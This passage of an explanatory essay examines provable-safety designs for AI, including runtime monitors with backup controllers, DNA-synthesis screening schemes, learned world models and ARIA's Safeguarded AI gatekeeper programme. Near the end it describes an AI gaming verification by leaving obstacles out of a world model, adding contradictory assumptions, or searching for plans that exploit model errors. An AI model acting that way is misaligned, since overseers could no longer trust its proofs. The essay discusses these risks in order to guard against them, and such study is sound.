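Suppose the vehicle from the earlier braking example has a monitor that checks the road every half second and a backup controller that only brakes. At up to 10.5 m/s, the vehicle needs at most 19.05 m to travel for half a second and then stop, so the monitor can let the AI keep driving until the next check whenever that much road is clear. Nobody has to verify the AI's driving, provided something else enforces the 10.5 m/s limit.

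On ice, with a deceleration of 2 m/s², the vehicle needs about 32.8 m to stop. A monitor that uses the dry-road figure will hand over control too late for the backup to avoid the obstacle. The design has moved the braking assumption from the AI to the backup, where it is easier to examine but still has to be true.

Critics have also argued that a system with a real guarantee would not need a monitor. But the guarantee is conditional on the world model, and the monitor checks some of the guarantee's conditions, though only through what it measures. Each reply considered so far still relies on some closed-world assumption.

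| Reply | What the model no longer needs | What it still rules out |
|---|---|---|
| use conservative bounds | exact values | larger disturbances, and quantities that it does not mention |
| use sets of human behaviours | probabilities for what people do | actions outside the set |
| choose a narrow task | a description of the whole world | outside objects that interfere with the task |
| verify a short period at a time | long-range predictions | harmful effects that appear later |
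| add a monitor and a backup | constant accuracy | errors that the monitor cannot detect in time |

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby reached a similar design from the tradition of safety engineering. In that tradition, engineers must understand a critical component almost completely, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler, well-understood guards. They acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning too. The half-second monitor has the same problem, because something has to determine that 19.05 m of road is clear.

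### A machine that makes DNA

Made-to-order DNA synthesis is a useful test of these replies because critics and defenders have both discussed it in detail. In Dalrymple and colleagues' version, an AI verifies that the risk of harm from each requested sequence stays below a conservative limit. Its world model describes how molecular structures cause disease, and critics consider such a model impossible. Three simpler designs avoid modelling the whole human body.

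| Design | What engineers would prove | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| list of banned sequences | the machine makes nothing on the list | everything else is harmless |
| model of entry into cells | no protein that the sequence encodes can get a virus into a human cell | there is no other route to harm |
| list of approved sequences | the machine makes only what is on the list | everything on the list is harmless, alone or combined |

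Dalrymple and colleagues mention, as an achievable early goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Its weakness is the closed-world assumption that any unlisted sequence is harmless, so it would accept a newly designed virus.

Some defenders prefer the second design. A program would compare each protein that the sequence encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let a virus in. This needs no simulation of a body, and it is cautious enough to reject some useful gene therapies too. But it assumes that letting a virus into human cells is the only harmful effect. It would accept sequences for some toxins that kill cells by making holes in their outer membranes, and for a virus that destroys wheat.

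In the third design, a biosafety board approves each sequence, and the machine rejects everything else, including sequences whose dangers nobody has imagined. The closed-world assumption therefore makes the design cautious here. The proof now has to cover only the machine and no biology. However, researchers often order a sequence because nobody has made it before, and the board would have to assess each new one.

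Even this design assumes that some actions will not happen. A customer could order two approved fragments and join them afterwards, or use an unprotected machine. Someone might also tamper with the hardware in a way the engineers' physical model does not include.

A buyer also has to know that the physical machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems. The programme's funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is separately supporting eleven early projects on verifying physical things. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* lists, as one question behind them, whether a component can carry markers deep inside it that prove where it came from.

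### Testing a learned world model

Nobody can write a complete model of an economy or an ecosystem by hand, so Dalrymple and colleagues expect machine learning to produce many world models. A language model could write them as probabilistic programs that people can read, or a neural network could estimate how probable each possible theory is, given the data. With more computation, these estimates can approach the correct probabilities for the theories being considered, but any theory left out keeps a probability of zero.

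The paper includes a simple formula for the effect of errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps is actually safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The formula assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step, given that no error has happened yet. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guarantee falls to 1 − *n*ε, which is zero for 1,000 steps.

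Testing can supply a value for ε. About 3,000 independent steps without an error would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.001, as long as the test conditions match the conditions of use. But conditions can change after testing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers, who may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them, making earlier test miles a poor guide.

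An AI that plans with the model can make the mismatch worse. If it searches thousands of plans for one the verifier will accept, it may find one that passes because the model is wrong about an unusual situation. Tests on ordinary situations would underestimate how often this happens.

Ammann's 2026 plan includes software that compares incoming observations with the model and alerts people to anomalies. For scientific models with uncertain causes, such as those of climate and epidemics, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This is more realistic, but a consistent model can still omit a cause that has not yet affected the data.

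### What cheap proof changes

The labour of finding proofs used to be a large obstacle, but it is becoming a much smaller one now that AI systems produce machine-checked proofs of famous open problems in mathematics. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, puts the original verification of the seL4 kernel at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. It also cites a 2025 benchmark in which language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in one verification language and 27% in another. A small, well-tested program can check each proof, so engineers don't have to trust the AI that found it.

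A world model is also easier to improve when proofs take little effort. When somebody thinks of a new obstacle, engineers can add it to the model and have an AI redo the proof the same day. They can also relax each assumption in turn to find out which ones the proof depends on.

But Ammann writes that as proof becomes automatic, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to examine carefully. Her programme is therefore developing tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. These tools may well find the sofa, but like language models that suggest preconditions, they cannot show that nothing else is missing.

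Automation also creates a risk if one AI writes both the model and the proof. A system is easier to prove safe if the model leaves out obstacles, so developers who reward successful proofs also reward omissions. An AI could even introduce contradictory assumptions, from which every conclusion follows. A proof checker would accept the result in both cases. Developers can guard against contradictions by requiring an example of a state that satisfies all the assumptions. Omissions are harder to catch, and catching them requires someone other than the AI to test the model against the world.

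### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began as an attempt to build such a system. It centred on a planned "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as a world model and safety specifications, together with machine-learning components that propose plans and generate guarantees. The gatekeeper would monitor other AI agents and keep their behaviour safe. Teams would then demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

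In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme and put the money into tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon acquire many of the abilities that a specialised team would have developed.

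ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. First-round projects continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. Ammann says another reason for the change was that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely.

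ARIA's *Funded projects* still states the goal of modelling and soundly over-approximating a wide range of application domains, although several of the theory projects have closed.

Cybersecurity suits formal proof because part of it is closed. ARIA limits its claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. Engineers can allow for every possible input without imagining each attack, as with the aircraft software that Astrée checked. The definition excludes attacks that rely on deceived employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software would not prevent most of the damage.

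ARIA does not treat the remaining assumptions as safe. It is offering £20 million for teams to build and verify software in eight-week cycles. In each cycle, a team works for six weeks, then an independent group spends a week trying to break the result. According to the call, a specification may be incomplete, and a list of threats may omit real ways to attack.

According to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA was inviting further applications in November 2026 and had not yet named the first cybersecurity teams. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so its main demonstrations will test AI-assisted proof on software, where the possible inputs are known, before anyone has tried the full gatekeeper in a furnished, occupied building.
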